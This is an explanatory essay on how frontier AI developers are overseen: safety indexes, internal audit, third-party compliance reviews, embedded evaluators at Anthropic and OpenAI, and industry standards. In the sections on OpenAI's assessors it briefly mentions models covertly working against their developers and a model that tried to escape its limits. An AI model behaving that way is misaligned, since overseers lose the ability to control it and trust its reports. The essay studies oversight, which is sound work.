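The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct, such as the tests a company publishes and its safety research. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Including this wider evidence can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail, but Google DeepMind ranks higher in the index.

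A study of earlier promises came closer to measuring whether companies keep their word. In 2023, leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as outside testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security and kept it private because the details could help attackers, but the public had no way to know.

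Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the label on a release can affect whether a safety promise applies. The company offered the model to users in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them. Google's defence would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but it is weak for a model that ordinary users could already choose, because they would have access to any dangerous ability it had, whether or not the release was called experimental.

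In August 2025 the journalist Jeff Horwitz obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages after Horwitz asked about them. A spokesman said they were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta's frontier framework doesn't cover this danger because it deals with catastrophes, but the episode shows that sign-off by several departments can fail, for example when each assumes that another has read the difficult passages of a long document.

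xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, replied to critics that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a card in August. That month it also issued the final framework, which left out capability thresholds that had been in the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded the missing ones. The draft was not yet binding, and xAI may have had technical objections to the numbers, but it removed them after building a model that had passed them.

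### Internal audit and the three lines

An internal auditor's job is to find such gaps before the press reports them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should adopt this corporate governance practice from other industries. He proposes a permanent team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board, usually through an audit committee.

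Under the three lines model, the people who build and sell a product form the first line and are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in the second line help, watch and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At Alder, the engineers and product managers would be the first line and the safety reviewers the second. Alder has nobody in the third line, so no one is assigned to check that the promised monitoring runs on launch day.

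Most publicly traded companies use some version of the model, but it fits AI developers imperfectly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and releases, which is first-line work, and also oversees compliance with the policy, which is second-line work. If he approves a release that breaks the policy, he is also responsible for identifying the violation.

Schuett expects three benefits. Auditors could discover practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Several failures in 2025 and 2026 were of the kind that auditors look for, because the company had a safeguard on paper and had not confirmed that it operated:

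- Anthropic's weapons filters did not cover contractors for eleven months. An auditor with a contractor's account could have sent a forbidden question and seen whether the filter blocked it.
- Reward code at both companies received reasoning it should not have seen. An auditor could have read a sample of what the code received.
- OpenAI's automatic stop did not work in September 2026. An auditor could have set off a false alarm in a training run and watched what happened.

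None of these tests requires unusual insight into AI, but someone has to be responsible for doing them and free to report an embarrassing result.

That freedom is the hardest part to secure. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an audit team, so that it tells the board what they want the board to hear. They may not need threats, because an executive who controls the team's budget, its access to computers and its members' next jobs can steer it towards harmless subjects. In 2002 the finance chief of WorldCom, an American telephone company, asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, who reported to him, to postpone an examination of the accounts. She continued, went to the board's audit committee, and exposed a fraud of $3.8 billion. Had she been more cautious about defying her boss, the fraud would have stayed hidden for longer. A board can reduce the risk of capture by hiring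 and dismissing the chief auditor itself, and by meeting that person without managers present.

Internal audit also slows work down, and its value depends on how well individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. People who understand both auditing and reinforcement learning are rare, and a developer's research teams will want to hire them. Even an excellent auditor only informs the board, and cannot stop a launch if the directors are unwilling to.

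### Third-party compliance reviews

An outside reviewer's career does not depend on the company, although the company may still pay for the review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent firm could check whether a developer follows its own rules. The reviewer might be a Big Four accounting firm, an AI evaluation group such as METR, a law firm or a combination. Accountants know how to examine a company and can lose their reputation if they do it badly. They are less likely to notice that a cybersecurity test gave the AI agent poor tools, so the more ambitious versions of the review add specialists.

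| | Minimal review | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A big accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| What they see | Published rules and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and interviews with staff | Also daily operations, monitoring systems and code |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
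| Effect of a breach | No delay | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Alder could easily pass the minimal review. Its framework contains a cyber threshold, and its organisation chart shows an executive who can postpone a launch. Reviewers who interviewed the testers would probably learn of the 10 March result, and those with access to the computers could see whether the monitoring system was running on 17 March. But an annual review in November would find all this eight months after the launch. To prevent the breach, Alder would need a review triggered by the launch, an option Homewood and colleagues also consider.

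Published review results matter to competitors as well as to the public. Credible reviews of every developer would help OpenAI confirm what safeguards a rival has, as its clause about rivals requires. Developers would also find it harder to excuse a weak safeguard by guessing that a rival's is weaker.

The objections to outside review are practical. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its models can leak the information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take managers' time, and employees may say less in front of an outsider. Companies can limit the security risk by having reviewers read documents in a monitored room, though this slows the work.

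A deeper limit is that a compliance review takes the rules as given. Judging whether they are good enough requires what the paper calls an adequacy review. A developer can therefore improve its compliance result by promising less, as it can under California's SB 53.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

In his essay on pacing the frontier, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to a more intrusive form of review by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and question the people who made them, whereas ordinary evaluators get only a few days to test a nearly finished model.

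Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which will involve testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic wrote that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

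Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes an existing partnership under which 30,000 people at Accenture would train on Claude to help the firm's clients adopt AI. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. Earlier in the year it had projected that its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year. If a Faculty employee found a reason to delay a Claude model, another part of Accenture might have to explain the delay to clients waiting for the model.

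On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture fails the condition about other business, but nothing published suggests that its fee depends on its findings.

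Accountants have already had this argument. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, the United States banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The law did not require proof that consulting fees had corrupted a particular auditor, because Congress decided that investors should not have to guess whether they had. Accenture itself grew out of Andersen's consulting business, though it had separated before the scandal.

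There are practical arguments for Anthropic's choice of Accenture. Accenture can supply many people quickly, knows how businesses use AI, and could survive losing Anthropic as a partner, whereas a small research group that depended on Anthropic's fees could not. The arrangement is also not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to add more evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. These arguments support using Accenture as one of several evaluators more strongly than they support making it the first.

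Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. In the long term it wants the money to come from a shared pool or from governments, so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they examine for income. METR, which was discussing a role in the programme with Anthropic, would use its own funds. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives. AFP notes that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that an evaluator with no ties to any developer may also have little experience of how developers work.

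### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November 2026 with four organisations, each of which examines a particular part of the company's work. thezvi describes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
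| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The most substantial of these may be Apollo Research's, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. By comparison, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain which questions it could not answer.

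METR chooses its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has opened to it. It can examine saved versions of the model and records of the model's behaviour, including cases that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. The scope of a second assessment, of the monitors themselves, has not yet been agreed.

Goodfire's position is more ambiguous. It specialises in interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and will help OpenAI find and correct faults. This work is useful, but closer to a contractor's than an inspector's. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

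Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". The assessors can't read Slack, where OpenAI's employees discuss their work, and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff, as Sydney Von Arx told NPR. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The researchers it had dismissed in October also called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

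thezvi points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For internal checks, this is the most important gap. An assessor could establish that a model tried to escape its limits without asking who approved the restart of 7 July. Transluce may come closest to filling the gap, because it and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

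### Who may publish

Earlier evaluators gave companies considerable control over what was published. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from several developers' internal models, and each participant decided which of its private information could appear in it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

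Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

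Anthropic said this account did not describe all its negotiations. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. This gives the least freedom to new evaluators, whose independence the public has had no chance to judge, though it makes sense if the worry is that an inexperienced evaluator will reveal a secret by accident. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets the evaluator disclose that OpenAI made major redactions.

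The companies' fear of leaks could also reduce the number of evaluators. One idea under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but very few people can do the work, and those who have worked inside two companies are the most likely to notice that one of them has left out a safeguard.

### The White House accord and a standards body

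In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their systems' abilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA had scored 0% for internal audit in the twelve-developer study.

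The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. It has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. But the commitment is flexible, since six weeks with one team and four months with another both count, and the company chooses the teams. The six signatories are half of the twelve developers in the study, and the other six, including Microsoft and Amazon, have not signed.

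Outside auditors will not soon replace the companies' own testers. Kumari found in November that most testing still happens inside the developers (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The science of testing is also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to many agents acting together. AI auditors also lack an agreed standard like the one financial auditors use to check a company's books, so they have to defend their standard as well as their findings.

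Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write such standards themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they want to start a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They know the technology best, but they would also have to meet the standards they write. If the standards required every developer to test its automatic stop, all three would have to pay for the tests, so each would have a reason to prefer a weaker requirement. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight.

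A bill called the FRONTIER Act would instead have outside experts judge whether a safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which a compliance review does not assess. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that this would be better than an industry-run body and would create a market for independent verification, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Such a market would help with the shortage of skilled people, but it would not by itself make them independent, because evaluators who compete for a developer's business have a reason to please the developer. Illinois will face the same problem when its audit requirement takes effect in 2028, unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor or pays the fee.
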